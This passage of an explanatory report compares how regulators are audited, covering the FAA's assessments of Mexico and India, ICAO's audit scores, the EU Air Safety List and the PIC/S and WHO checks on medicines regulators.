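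Estimates of the money lost range from US$460 million (Aviación al Día) to US$1 billion (Aviacionline). Any estimate depends on how much the airlines would have grown without the freeze, which nobody can observe. The loss was probably large compared with the cost of preventing it, since Rodríguez's 40% budget increase came to about US$7.5 million.

### What did the threat of another downgrade do in 2026?

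After the restoration, AFAC's funding fell again. *MEXICO's FAA is in trouble again* (2026), from the consultancy JDA Aviation Technology Solutions, reproduces an August 2026 news article that put the drop at 37% since 2023. The article's peso figures, a cut of 244 million from 902 million, imply a drop of 27%. Either way, AFAC's funding was far below the 2 billion pesos a year it said it needed, and it lacked the trained staff to inspect all Mexican airlines fully. The article also reported that Mexico had promised a bigger budget to regain Category 1. The FAA could hold Mexico to that promise only by assessing it again.

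The FAA inspected AFAC, Mexico's aviation regulator, from 10 to 14 August 2026, after Mexican officials had answered a 339-question questionnaire. During the visit, three insiders told El Financiero (*EU detecta fallas clave en la AFAC*, 2026) that the FAA had already found a lack of trained staff and problems in how AFAC certifies aviation English. One of them said AFAC was doing "very badly" and "worse than last time."

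News of 21 findings came out in mid-October. Within a week the Mexican government had promised AFAC more money, 100 operational staff and new regulatory measures to correct the faults and keep Category 1 (Na’a, 2026, *México refuerza regulador aéreo tras auditoría de seguridad de EU*). This is good evidence that the threat of a downgrade can make a government act, because Mexico had let the funding fall for three years and promised more only when its rating was at risk.

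It is less clear whether the money will arrive in time. Montañez Romero (2026), in *Desaira México alertas aéreas*, reported in December that AFAC had a committed ceiling of 1.4 billion pesos, well short of 2 billion. The finance ministry was holding back part of it until AFAC hired specialists. That protects the treasury against posts that exist only on paper, as India's did, but it is difficult for an agency that struggles to pay enough to attract people.

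The transport ministry has since admitted that the FAA's three audits over 15 years found the same failings. El Financiero's *¿Adiós a la categoría 1?* (2026) lists these as too little money, too few technical staff, out-of-date training for safety inspectors and outdated national law. Deputy minister Tania Carro said the current findings were "the same" as last time. Mexico therefore did enough to satisfy the FAA twice while its rating was in danger, but the pressure faded once the rating was safe, and the underlying problem was not fixed.

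FAA auditors are due back from 16 to 18 December to review the findings, and the ruling should follow in February. Outsiders will find it hard to judge Mexico's progress before then. Carro said the details would stay confidential during the audit, although Mexico had disclosed preliminary findings in earlier audits. The number of findings is also uncertain, because the minister cited 19 in early December, while El Financiero still counts 21.

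By early September, India's regulator, the DGCA, had audited four of the country's main airlines (IndiGo, Air India, Akasa Air and SpiceJet) and made serious findings. *DGCA finds ‘serious findings in top airlines’ during audit* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reported that the airlines had to respond and might face further action. The FAA conducted its own audit from 16 to 20 November.

The Indian audits are weaker evidence that the threat works than Mexico's promises are. An Air India Boeing 787 crashed just after take-off from Ahmedabad in 2025, killing 260 people, and several helicopter accidents followed in 2026, so the DGCA had strong reasons at home to look harder at airlines. The audits also took place shortly before an FAA visit, which gave the inspectors fresh records to sample, and they are little evidence of how closely the DGCA watches airlines in an ordinary year. Still, they found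 serious problems that the airlines now have to answer for.

The FAA briefed senior DGCA officials when it finished, but it has not released the result. According to the Hindi-language newspaper Jagran (2026), the result will take at least a few months, and India remains in Category 1 until then.

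## How do ICAO audits measure a country's oversight?

The FAA rates only countries with an aviation link to the United States, but ICAO tries to audit all 193 of its member states. It had reached 187 of them by the end of 2024, according to its *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. ICAO gives each country a percentage score instead of a pass or a fail, and it cannot restrict flights.

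The programme, USOAP, grew out of a voluntary one. Accidents had been rising since the late 1980s, and ICAO expected growing traffic to cause more. In March 1996 it began assessing countries at their request, according to its audit manual. Only the assessed government saw the full report. Within two years the assessments had found so many weak regulators that member states agreed to compulsory audits, which began in January 1999.

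The first audits covered crew licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. In 2005 ICAO extended them to its other safety rules, including those on airports, air traffic services and accident investigation, and committed to auditing every state at least once in six years. Two years later the member states asked for options to replace that cycle when it ended. A study group compared six and preferred continuous monitoring, mainly because it would be cheaper and easier to sustain.

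Continuous monitoring started in January 2013. Governments now fill in questionnaires and grade themselves against the audit questions on an ICAO website. ICAO uses their answers, along with accident rates, traffic growth, earlier results and information from partners such as the FAA, to decide which countries to visit. It verifies what governments submit only when it audits them or checks their corrections. ICAO may therefore depend on a regulator to report that its best inspectors have left.

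### How the score works

Auditors work through a standard list of questions, which had 790 questions in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. Each question belongs to one of the eight critical elements and to one of eight subject areas, such as airworthiness or aerodromes. ICAO's *Overview of USOAP CMA* (2023) sums up the standard of proof as "show me". If the government cannot produce enough evidence, auditors mark the answer unsatisfactory, with no partial credit.

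The effective implementation score is the share of satisfactory answers:

**Score (%) = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100**

Questions about things a country does not do, such as designing aircraft, are left out of both numbers.

For example, ICAO audited Nigeria from 30 August to 11 September 2023, and African Pilot (2026) reported that 53 aerodrome questions were unsatisfactory. The magazine's figures are consistent with a total of 124 applicable questions, which would leave 71 satisfactory and give a score of 71 ÷ 124 × 100, or about 57%.

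Nigeria scored about 70% overall in the same audit but failed more than two in five of the questions about its airports. The overall score alone doesn't show this, but ICAO's public results page also gives scores by subject area.

Scores can differ even more between critical elements. In West and Central Africa, the ICAO region that includes Nigeria, the average at the end of 2024 was 83% for legislation, 48% for surveillance and 36% for the resolution of safety issues. The worldwide averages were 78%, 63% and 57%. Countries are generally better at passing aviation laws than at inspecting airlines and making them fix what inspectors find.

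The overall score can hide this because it counts every question equally. Only 113 of the 790 questions concern surveillance, and 52 concern resolving safety issues. Suppose a country never inspects airlines after certifying them and never makes them correct faults, but does everything else perfectly. If all 790 questions apply, it would score 79% (625 ÷ 790), about ten points above the world average. It would still fail under the FAA's rule, which puts a country in Category 2 for a single deficient critical element.

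A country's score can also change when its regulator has not. ICAO revises the questions every few years, and recalculating the world average with the 2020 edition lowered it by 1.53 points. Small differences between years are therefore weak evidence that a country's oversight has changed.

### How often does ICAO check?

A full audit takes about two weeks on site, compared with five days for an FAA assessment. ICAO also makes shorter visits and checks some corrections from its headquarters in Montreal. The counts in the table come from ICAO (2025), a progress report to its Assembly.

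| Activity | What ICAO does | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit | Examines the whole oversight system on site | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| Focused audit | Examines selected questions or one subject area | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Validation mission | Visits to see whether the government has corrected known faults | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Off-site validation | Reviews evidence of corrections, mostly to laws and procedures | 12 | 1 | 3 |

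ICAO's total for the three years is 97 activities, but that includes 14 workshops.

Thirty-six full audits in three years is an average of 12 a year. At that rate, ICAO would need more than 15 years to audit all 187 countries again, compared with six under the old cycle. It completed 15 audits in 2025, some of them limited in scope, and has planned 21 for 2027. Even at 21 a year, a country would go about nine years between audits.

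Some countries have gone much longer between audits. A working paper by ICAO (2026) lists the visit that produced each Asian and Pacific country's aerodromes score. South Korea's 98% dates from an audit in May 2008, and ICAO scheduled the next one for December 2026. Brunei's 80% dates from early 2007. ICAO gives priority to riskier countries, so South Korea can reasonably wait longer than Nigeria. But an 18-year-old score is poor evidence about a regulator today, because its senior staff may all have changed.

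ICAO compared repeat audits between 2014 and 2024 and found that scores rose in 50 cases, by an average of 21 points, and fell in 39, by an average of 15. ICAO takes the average gain of about five points as a sign that the programme works. The declines matter more to anyone relying on an old score, because 44% of repeat audits produced a lower score than the one before. In 2022–2024 the declines were large enough to cancel out the gains. Some of these changes may reflect new audit questions. ICAO also prefers to audit risky countries, which probably makes declines look more common than they are among countries in general.

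Scores also take longer to reflect declines in oversight than improvements. Validation missions and off-site checks look at faults that a government says it has corrected, so they usually raise a score. A score normally doesn't fall until the next audit. Nigeria's overall score rose to 91.45% after a validation mission in April 2026, according to Logistafrica's *Nigeria* (2026), less than three years after the audit. If Nigeria's oversight now gets worse, its score could stay at 91% for much longer than that.

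Governments can also delay the process. They postponed ten activities in 2022–2024 and seven in 2025. Bahrain put off an audit due in December 2025 and then its replacement in mid-2026, and ICAO's plan for 2027 doesn't include a new date. A government that keeps postponing may now receive a mandatory information request (a formal demand for evidence) and eventually a significant safety concern.

Staffing limits how much ICAO can speed up its audits. It says demand for audits exceeds what its own staff can handle. At the end of 2024 it had 114 qualified auditors on its roster, many of them lent by national governments. This arrangement makes ICAO less dependent on any single government than the FAA is, but it needs governments both to supply auditors and to let them in.

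ICAO may start to limit how long old audit results count. Serkan Simitcioglu, who took charge of the audits in 2026, said in ICAO's *Insight* (2026) that there was "a clear need to explore the option of time thresholds". ICAO has not yet made a formal decision.

### What is a significant safety concern?

Even the lowest score does not automatically trigger a penalty or a public warning. A significant safety concern requires evidence that the state is letting someone use a licence, certificate or other approval without meeting the minimum requirements, and that this creates an immediate risk to international aviation. An airline that keeps flying although its regulator never checked its maintenance arrangements might qualify, while an out-of-date handbook would normally be an ordinary finding.

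Evidence of a safety concern can come from an audit or from information that ICAO collects between visits. If ICAO needs more, it can send a mandatory information request, as it did four times in 2022–2024 and twice in 2025. A government can respond with immediate measures to remove the danger, such as suspending the approval in question. In 2015, Thailand had 90 days to make improvements before ICAO publicly declared its concern.

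Since 2006 ICAO has notified all member governments of these concerns through a fast-track procedure on a restricted website. In 2014 it began telling the public about unresolved ones too. The public notice names the country and the kind of activity affected, such as airlines or airports, but only governments receive the technical details.

To close a concern, the government submits evidence that it has fixed the problem. Once that evidence looks sufficient, ICAO normally sends a validation mission to confirm the fix on site, and headquarters reviews the results.

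ICAO identified 11 concerns in 2022–2024 and closed five. Nine were still open at the end of 2024, in six countries:

- Bhutan
- Democratic Republic of the Congo
- Ecuador
- Liberia
- Russia
- Zimbabwe

One of the nine warnings dated from 2018, so even ICAO's most urgent type of warning can remain in place for more than six years. Judging by the figures, only three were open at the start of 2022. The number may have risen because oversight got worse during the pandemic, or because ICAO found more problems once it could travel again.

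ICAO's *Annual Report of the Council to the Assembly 2025* reports one new safety concern and mentions no closures, which would bring the total to ten at the end of 2025. The number may have fallen since, because ICAO completed a validation mission to Bhutan in May 2026.

### What happens if ICAO finds a problem?

ICAO does not ban airlines or order other countries to do so. Its manual says that ICAO respects each state's authority over its own safety oversight, including how to correct deficiencies. A country with an open safety concern promises to report its progress regularly.

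The pressure comes from other governments. ICAO's *USOAP Results* says it gives all member states the detailed findings so they can take whatever action they think necessary. In 2014, for instance, the FAA made its own decision to downgrade India after ICAO raised two safety concerns.

ICAO shares these concerns with every government, but some may not act on them. Of the six countries with open concerns at the end of 2024, only Russia was in Category 2 on the FAA's list of April 2025. Some of the others may have had no US rating to lose.

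This division of labour should make it easier for ICAO to be frank, because it can report a problem without having to decide whether to disrupt a country's air traffic. But a second authority has to reach its own decision before anything happens to the country's airlines, which adds to the lag.

### Do the scores only measure paperwork?

A regulator may score well on yes-or-no questions by keeping good files. ICAO has found some evidence of this in air navigation, where regulators often write their inspectors' guidance to mirror the audit questions. This may help at the next audit, but it often leaves inspectors unsure what to verify and how.

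The audits do cover more than documents, however. Of the 790 questions, 398 concern implementation, meaning licensing, surveillance and the resolution of safety issues. Auditors have to check 525 of the 790 on site. Countries also score much lower on surveillance than on legislation, which suggests that auditors can tell a good handbook from a good inspection.

Countries have nevertheless improved more at setting up oversight systems than at carrying out oversight. Between 2014 and 2024, the world average rose by almost ten points for the five "establishment" elements, but by less than five for surveillance and only two for the resolution of safety issues. The largest gain, nearly 15 points, was in qualified technical personnel. ICAO counts this element as establishment, but it also affects how well a regulator works.

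ICAO asked a group of experts to review its audit questions. According to ICAO's *Report on the Evolution of the USOAP CMA*, the group aimed to make the whole set reflect what a regulator can do and to reduce the administrative burden. ICAO's *Recommendations Made by the Group of Experts* sets out the principle that the questions need to relate to safety oversight, which suggests that some did not. ICAO then cut the list from 943 questions to 790.

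ICAO also marked 212 of its audit questions as priority questions, where a failure may mean the country cannot find or fix dangerous problems. Governments can now see separate scores for the priority questions and for implementation. These should be more useful than the overall score to anyone deciding whether to trust a regulator, though 88 of the priority questions still concern setting up an oversight system rather than implementing it.

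ICAO made a more ambitious attempt to measure performance when it assessed state safety programmes, the systems governments use to identify and manage aviation risks. Its assessors judged how mature each part of a programme was in practice, rather than marking each answer satisfactory or unsatisfactory. They assessed only six countries in 2022 and 2023: Australia, Brazil, Czechia, Italy, Singapore and the United Kingdom. None of these has an obviously weak regulator, so the assessments provide little evidence of how well the method would expose one.

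ICAO suspended the separate assessments in 2024 to build them into ordinary audits. The new questions are still about performance, but auditors will again mark each one satisfactory or unsatisfactory. This makes the results easier to combine with the existing score but loses the finer scale.

Part of the change took effect on 1 August 2026, when audits began to include new questions on how regulators oversee companies' safety management. ICAO trained more than 110 auditors to distinguish a process that formally exists from one that people actually use. It had not yet announced a start date for the questions about state safety programmes.

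## When does the European Union ban a whole country's airlines?

ICAO leaves it to others to act on its audits. The EU can do so by banning airlines through its Air Safety List, first published in March 2006.

The EU's list of banned airlines is based on two laws. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 2111/2005* (2005) contains the criteria and most of the procedure. The list itself is in the annexes to *Commission Regulation (EC) No 474/2006* (2006), which the European Commission, the EU's executive, amends whenever it adds or removes an airline. To draw up the first list, the Commission collected the bans that member states had imposed separately and decided which ones to apply across the EU. Every member state must enforce the list, so a banned airline cannot fly to a more lenient member state instead.

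### What counts against a regulator?

Some of the criteria concern the airline itself. Serious faults that inspectors find on its parked aircraft count against it, as do accidents that point to a deeper problem and safety bans by countries outside the EU. The Commission also considers whether the airline answers questions promptly and has a credible plan to correct its faults.

The other criteria concern whether the airline's regulator is unable or unwilling to deal with safety problems. A regulator may seem unwilling if it doesn't cooperate when European officials raise concerns. To judge its ability, the Commission looks at the country's ICAO audits and whether other states have refused or revoked permission for that country's airlines. It also checks whether an airline has its main place of business in the country that certified it, because a regulator can hardly supervise a company whose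 managers and workshops are somewhere else.

No score or number of faults automatically leads to a country-wide ban. The Commission decides each case on its merits, so its decisions are harder to predict than those of the FAA, which puts a country in Category 2 if one critical element is deficient. The Commission also applies a different legal test, which is whether airlines meet international standards, and it treats a weak regulator as evidence that they may not.

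Algeria's case in 2026 shows how much depends on judgement. ICAO audited the country in February 2025 and found serious failings in licensing, surveillance and resolving safety issues. By May 2026 the Algerian regulator had carried out only 12% of its plans to correct faults in flight operations, staff licensing and airworthiness. It told European officials that one airline, Air Express Algeria, had corrected all but one of its faults and would fix the last in September. The airline then told them the work would take until the end of the year.

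The Commission concluded that this contradiction had damaged the regulator's credibility, but it banned only Air Express Algeria. It asked member states to prioritise inspecting other Algerian airlines' aircraft. The Commission's regulation, published in Polish as *Rozporządzenie wykonawcze Komisji (UE) 2026/1317* (2026), does not explain why the ban covered only one airline.

### From evidence to a ban

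Member states and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) must send the Commission any information that could affect the list. Much of this information comes from ramp inspections, in which national inspectors examine foreign aircraft between flights. The Commission also uses ICAO and FAA findings, according to EUbusiness' *New EU Air Safety List* (2019), a copy of the Commission's questions and answers that the site has since updated.

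The Commission then consults the foreign regulator if it can, by letter or during a visit, and preferably with EASA and the member states. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/660* (European Commission, 2023) also requires it to disclose the main facts to the airline, which has 10 working days to comment in writing. If the case concerns several airlines from one country, the Commission only has to send the facts to their regulator. A well-run airline may therefore have to rely on a regulator whose competence is in doubt to pass on the facts.

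An airline can ask to present its case to the EU Air Safety Committee, which is chaired by the Commission and consists of aviation experts from all the member states. The committee gives its opinion by qualified majority, although all its decisions up to late 2023 were unanimous. The Commission then adopts a regulation changing the list. By law, the Commission must check at least every three months whether the list needs updating, but the committee normally meets only two or three times a year.

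The process took almost six months for Air Express Algeria. EASA rejected the airline's application to fly to the EU on 19 December 2025. The Commission told the airline on 4 March 2026 that its case would go to the committee, which heard it on 19 May. The ban followed 20 days later, on 8 June, so most of the time went on getting the case to a hearing.

The Commission also monitors some countries without banning all their airlines. Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2026/1317* (2026), which reproduces part of the June regulation in English, records that the Commission briefed the committee about aviation safety in nine countries. Five had no country-wide ban: Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan, South Sudan and Uzbekistan. These briefings serve as an early warning but don't restrict flights.

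### What happens in an emergency?

A member state that discovers an unforeseen danger can immediately ban an airline from its own territory, but it must inform the Commission and ask for an EU-wide ban. If the Commission declines to list the airline, the state may keep its own ban only when the safety problem specifically affects that state.

If urgent national measures don't remove a serious risk, the Commission can impose a provisional ban across the EU. It does not have to disclose its case to the airline first. Within 10 working days it must take the matter to the committee and decide whether to confirm, change, extend or revoke the ban.

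These powers let European governments act within days, but they are designed for an evident danger from an airline's flights. A regulator that slowly loses its inspectors may not produce such a danger for years. The emergency procedure stops flights faster once a danger is found, but it doesn't help anyone notice the regulator's decline sooner.

### How much harsher is a ban than a cap on growth?

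The EU can restrict an airline to particular aircraft, ban it completely, or ban every airline that a country certifies. The table compares these measures with the cap on growth that the FAA imposes through Category 2.

| Measure | Airlines affected | Flights they may make with their own aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| US cap on growth | All those from the country | Existing US services, but no new ones |
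| EU operating restrictions | One airline | EU flights with specified aircraft only |
| EU ban on one airline | One airline | None to, from, within or over the EU |
| EU country-wide ban | All those certified in the country, apart from any exceptions | None to, from, within or over the EU |

A country-wide ban covers even airlines the Commission doesn't know about, but it can have exceptions. Angola's airlines have been banned since 2008, but the Commission has cleared two of them, TAAG Angola Airlines and Heli Malongo.

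A ban is much worse than a cap for an airline that already flies to Europe, because it ends those flights and also closes EU airspace to the airline. An airline with no European flights loses less, because under either measure it cannot start flights with its own aircraft but can hire an aircraft and crew from an acceptable airline. The European Commission notes that the hired aircraft may be painted in the banned airline's colours, so passengers may not realise that another airline is flying them.

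A listing can also drive away customers outside Europe. In a survey in early 2026, only 8% of Europeans said they would still book with a listed airline. The actual effect is probably smaller, because only half of those surveyed had heard of the list and 12% checked it before flying.

### Who is on the list?

The latest update, in June 2026, left 154 airlines under a ban. The Commission's announcement, reprinted in Kurzy.cz's *Commission updates EU Air Safety List* (2026), divides them into three groups:

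- 126 airlines from 16 countries whose regulators provide inadequate oversight
- 22 Russian airlines
- six individual airlines from Algeria, Iran, Iraq, Venezuela and Zimbabwe

Another two airlines, Iran Air and North Korea's Air Koryo, may fly to the EU only with certain types of aircraft.

Weak national oversight therefore accounts for 82% of the bans. The share would be higher if it included the Russian airlines, which the Commission lists separately. They fly leased Western aircraft that Russia re-registered without the owners' consent, and the Commission says the Russian authorities cannot guarantee that these aircraft are airworthy.

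In November 2009 the list had at least 228 airlines from 15 countries with country-wide bans, according to a Commission report summarised by Parltrack. The number of airlines has since fallen by almost half, while the number of countries has hardly changed. The number of airlines is a poor measure of safety because it depends on how many certificates weak regulators have issued.

The European Union sometimes bans one airline before it bans the whole country's airlines. The Commission banned one Angolan airline in 2007 and the rest in 2008 (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2476*, 2025). In December 2024 the EU's list of banned airlines included one from Tanzania and one from Suriname, and by June 2026 both countries had country-wide bans. A single airline's faults may lead European officials to examine its regulator closely.

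The June list still appears to be in force in early December. In mid-November, the new head of Armenia's regulator called for the country's airlines to be removed from the list faster, according to the Armenian newspaper Aravot (2026). Another update may come soon, since the Commission updated the list in late November or December in each of the previous three years.

### How did Kyrgyzstan get off the list?

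European experts visited Kyrgyzstan from 10 to 15 September 2006, and the Commission banned all the country's airlines on 12 October. According to The Times of Central Asia's *Kyrgyz Airlines See EU Flight Ban Lifted After Two Decades* (2026), the Commission did so because the regulator lacked the capacity to enforce international standards, and because most of the airlines the experts inspected had Kyrgyz certificates but no principal place of business in Kyrgyzstan.

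The ban lasted almost 20 years. The reforms that the Kyrgyz government presented to the committee began only in 2022, when the regulator was restructured and more technical staff were recruited. Daryo, an Uzbek news site, reported that President Sadyr Japarov also stopped the regulator from certifying new airlines and ordered inspections of those operating abroad. Kyrgyzstan changed its aviation law in October 2025.

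Between December 2025 and February 2026, the regulator reassessed every airline under the new rules, and the number of active certificates fell from 21 to eight. ch-aviation (2026) reports seven active certificates after five recent suspensions, though the two counts may refer to different dates. By either count, the regulator made its job easier before the EU assessed its ability to do it, because the same number of inspectors can watch fewer airlines more closely.

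EU assessors returned in March 2026 and found a working system with some weaknesses, including gaps in how the regulator supervised workshops that test aircraft parts for hidden damage. By the hearing on 20 May, the regulator reported that it had dealt with 19 of the assessors' 23 observations and seven of their 12 recommendations. The Commission lifted the ban on 8 June without waiting for the rest.

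The committee wants a report on Kyrgyzstan before each of its meetings, and member states are to prioritize inspecting Kyrgyz aircraft. The Commission stressed that the Kyrgyz regulator needs stable leadership and continued government support. Mexico's funding cuts after it regained Category 1 show why continued support matters.

The ban quickly kept Kyrgyz aircraft out of Europe, but it seems to have improved the regulator only slowly. Armenia has also been slow. The Commission banned its airlines in June 2020, and the Armenian regulator took until December 2024 to submit the corrective plan that the EU assessed in 2025. A full ban puts more pressure on airlines than a cap on growth, but neither can make a government hire inspectors. Kyrgyzstan may also have had little European traffic to lose, in which case the ban would have hurt the country less than its severity suggests.

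### What do airlines need before their first flight?

An airline that leaves the list still needs a third country operator authorisation from EASA, which examines the airline's safety before commercial flights to the EU begin. For example, Kyrgyzstan's state-owned Asman Airlines plans to fly to Germany when it receives two Airbus aircraft, due in March 2027, but it must obtain this authorisation first.

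Air Tanzania failed at this stage in 2024. EASA found safety problems and refused the authorisation, and the Commission added the airline to the list that December, according to AviTrader's *European Commission updates EU air safety list, banns Air Tanzania within EU*. The same thing happened to the Iraqi airline Fly Baghdad in 2023, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission updates EU Air Safety List and bans Fly Baghdad* reported. The refusal alone keeps such an airline from starting commercial flights to the EU. The listing adds a public warning, which can also reach people booking flights elsewhere.

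The authorisation is a partial exception to recognition, because EASA does not rely on the home regulator's certificate alone. Air Express Algeria was certified, but it could not produce verifiable evidence of a training programme for its flight crews. EASA took six and a half months to refuse its application. If the airline stayed out of Europe while it waited, the delay exposed no one in the EU to its flights. However, European officials have to examine foreign airlines themselves, which is work that recognition is supposed to save them.

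However, Air Express Algeria had flown medical evacuations into the EU without the required authorisation. It flew them under the rules for private aviation, although they were commercial flights. Checking airlines before their first flight works only if someone also stops them from flying without authorisation.

It is harder to withdraw permission from an airline that is already flying. TAAG Angola Airlines has been under heightened EASA surveillance since November 2024. EASA found 16 breaches in April 2025 and 12 new ones a year later, though the second audit also closed an earlier, serious finding. In the meantime, Angola's regulator gave incomplete answers to four formal letters from the Commission, but the Commission still left TAAG off the list in June 2026. TAAG's faults may be less serious than Air Express Algeria's, but Air Express Algeria was also an applicant and had to satisfy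 EASA before it could start. An airline that already has an authorisation, as TAAG does, can normally keep flying until European officials decide to stop it.

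## How do medicines regulators check and grade one another?

Medicines regulators mostly examine one another, whereas the FAA and the European Commission judge other countries' aviation regulators from outside. PIC/S, the network of inspectorates, sends teams from its member authorities to assess applicants and reassess existing members. WHO runs a separate system that also covers a regulator's other work, such as approving new medicines, and it publishes a list of regulators that others can rely on.

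PIC/S dates from 1995 and grew out of the Pharmaceutical Inspection Convention, a 1970 treaty that provides for mutual recognition of inspections. PIC/S is a much looser association under Swiss law, and its members are regulators rather than governments. Under its *Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme* (2019), no member has to share an inspection report or accept another member's conclusions.

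PIC/S membership is evidence that an inspectorate works to a common standard, but it doesn't amount to recognition, because the other members decide for themselves how far to rely on that inspectorate. PIC/S's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) describes a survey, with 35 replies, in which national law was the main barrier to relying on other members' inspections.

### What does it take to join PIC/S?

An applicant needs an inspection system comparable to those of existing members. Its inspectors must be suitably qualified and experienced. They or the official laboratories must be able to demand a manufacturer's quality control records and samples. The inspectorate must use the PIC/S guide to good manufacturing practice or an equivalent. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures and internal audits that keep its own work up to standard.

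A regulator that isn't sure it is ready to apply for membership can first ask for a gap check of up to two years, which PIC/S's *Pre-Accession* describes. PIC/S points out what is missing but does not check whether the regulator fixes it. Kazakhstan's medicines agency finished this stage in 2017 and did not apply for membership until March 2025.

PIC/S's *Guidelines for Accession to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme* (2025) set out the formal procedure:

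1. The applicant assesses itself against the PIC/S audit checklist, sends in its laws and procedures, and pays a charge (24,000 Swiss francs in 2025).
2. PIC/S appoints a lead assessor and at least one deputy from its member authorities, and they review the documents.
3. An audit team visits the country, examines the inspectorate's records, and watches its inspectors carry out at least two factory inspections.
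4. The team asks for corrections and recommends accepting or rejecting the application.
5. A compliance subcommittee reviews the report, and the full PIC/S committee decides. Every existing member has to agree.

The process should take no more than six years. PIC/S can pause this time limit for up to 12 months if, for example, the applicant's country is passing a new law, and it can freeze an application for longer because of a war or a pandemic.

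| Applicant | Applied | Site visit | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan | January 2021 | April 2025 | Joined in January 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | February 2020 | March 2023 | Joined in July 2023 |
| Bulgaria | August 2018 | February 2023 | Joined in July 2023 |
| Armenia | September 2017 | None reported | Told in 2023 to prepare a new application |
| Russia | December 2020 | None | Application frozen in 2022 |

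Jordan took almost five years to join PIC/S. It had been assigned assessors by September 2021, but PIC/S postponed their visit until the country's official medicines laboratory had completed its accreditation. The process moved fairly quickly after the visit. The committee voted unanimously in November 2025 to admit Jordan, which became the 57th member in January 2026, according to PIC/S (2026).

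However, a long wait doesn't prove that the check was thorough. PIC/S took 13 months just to appoint Saudi Arabia's assessors, and pandemic travel restrictions delayed the visit to Bulgaria. Armenia's case is better evidence that the entry requirements are strict. The agency that applied was only one of several Armenian authorities responsible for regulating medicines factories. After six years, PIC/S told it to work on a new application with the others.

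### What do the assessors look at?

PIC/S uses the same checklist for applicants and existing members. The version in PIC/S (2022) is based on a guide by the Canadian health ministry. It has 78 numbered indicators, but PIC/S merged two, leaving 77. The checklist groups the indicators by subject and ranks each group by importance.

| Importance | Examples |
|---|---|
| Critical | Legal power to enter factories and seize products; procedures for dealing with firms that break the rules; access to a qualified laboratory |
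| Very important | Enough inspectors; a training programme; rules on conflicts of interest |
| Important | A way for firms to appeal; secure storage of inspection data |

Only one PIC/S indicator covers the number of inspectors, and it is not ranked as critical, although staff shortages contributed to the aviation downgrades of India, Thailand and Mexico. The indicator measures staffing against the inspectorate's own inspection programme, so a regulator that has lost staff could in principle still pass by planning fewer inspections, unless the assessors object to the plan.

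Assessors check 30 of the indicators from documents alone, including nearly all of those about legislation. For 13 others, they watch inspectors at work and check whether they examine the critical stages of manufacturing, change their plan when they find something worrying, and reach a verdict that fits their findings. This is much closer to a regulator's everyday work than a file review, but two or three inspections are a small sample, and the inspectors know the assessors are watching.

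### How does PIC/S reassess its members?

PIC/S introduced its Joint Reassessment Programme in 2000 to hold old and new members to the same requirements. A reassessment follows the same procedure as an application. The committee decides to reassess a member and appoints a team, and the member submits a questionnaire and checklist. The team reviews them, visits the inspectorate, and watches factory inspections. It then writes a report, and the member prepares a plan to correct any faults. The process ends when the committee endorses the report.

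PIC/S treats an audit under the EU's Joint Audit Programme as equivalent to its own. It sometimes also combines its visits with audits that Canada or the EU carries out under mutual recognition agreements. This avoids a lot of duplicate work, but if one audit team misses a problem, the error may carry over into several systems.

The 2019 Scheme requires reassessment "on a regular basis" but sets no fixed interval. The compliance subcommittee also reviews messages from inspectorates that might justify a reassessment. Like ICAO, the subcommittee may therefore depend on regulators to report their own decline.

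PIC/S says a reassessment usually takes several years. Six were under way in 2023, and none of them finished that year:

- Taiwan had its site visit in the autumn, and the report was due for discussion in 2024.
- Indonesia was due for reassessment in 2020 but got its audit team only in November 2023.
- Japan and South Korea also got their teams that November.
- The visit to the US FDA slipped from October 2023 to April 2024.
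- South Africa had no date for a visit.

South Africa's reassessment had by then been delayed since 2019, partly because of the pandemic and partly because the country's regulator asked for postponements. The regulator submitted its documents in September 2021, but the lead assessor stepped down in 2022 and PIC/S did not nominate a successor until May 2023. These delays don't suggest that the South African inspectorate was weak, but if it had been, PIC/S would have taken more than four years to find out.

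The assessors are colleagues of the people they assess. In 2023 a Taiwanese official was leading the team for Indonesia while Taiwan was itself being reassessed, and an FDA official was deputy lead for South Korea while the FDA waited for its own visit. The Danish official who chaired the compliance subcommittee was also lead assessor for Jordan and South Africa, so his own subcommittee would review his reports, though he may step aside when it does. The pool of experienced assessors is small, and most of them can expect to meet again with the roles reversed.

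### What can happen to a member that fails?

Normally the member corrects its faults while the compliance subcommittee monitors its progress. The committee may also send a team back to check.

Under the 2019 Scheme, the committee can suspend a member for a set period if it no longer meets the requirements, or stops attending meetings and paying its share. If the member hasn't fixed the problem by the end of that period, the committee can exclude it with immediate effect, but only if all the other members consent. PIC/S has 57 members, so any one of the other 56 can block an exclusion. The Scheme does not specify the majority needed for a suspension, but PIC/S says its committee takes all decisions unanimously, so a suspension is probably about as hard to agree on. The EU's Air Safety Committee, by contrast, doesn't need unanimity.

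A member can also withdraw by giving three months' notice, in which case no vote is needed. When a government merges or splits its medicines authorities, PIC/S examines the new body and then either reassesses it or invites it to apply for membership. This is a useful safeguard because an inspectorate can lose its experienced staff all at once in a reorganisation. It doesn't cover an authority that loses staff slowly while keeping the same name and structure.

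PIC/S adopted a revised Scheme in Istanbul on 2 November 2026, and it took effect that day. According to PIC/S, the revision puts more emphasis on members relying on one another's inspections and creates a separate membership category called "Participating Organisations". It also gives the PIC/S training academy a larger role, clarifies the powers of the committee and the secretariat, and updates the rules on accounts and audits. The main changes PIC/S announced do not concern suspension, exclusion or the timing of reassessments, so the 2019 rules on those points are probably largely unchanged.

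### How does WHO grade a regulator?

PIC/S looks mainly at how a regulator inspects factories, while WHO's Global Benchmarking Tool covers the whole regulatory system. The tool divides a regulator's work into functions, such as approving medicines for sale, inspecting manufacturers, monitoring side effects, overseeing clinical trials, and checking batches of vaccine before use. WHO then gives the regulator a maturity level from 1 to 4.

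| Maturity level | What it means |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some parts of a regulatory system exist |
| 2 | The system is developing and performs some essential functions |
| 3 | The system is stable and works well as a whole |
| 4 | The system performs at an advanced level and keeps improving |

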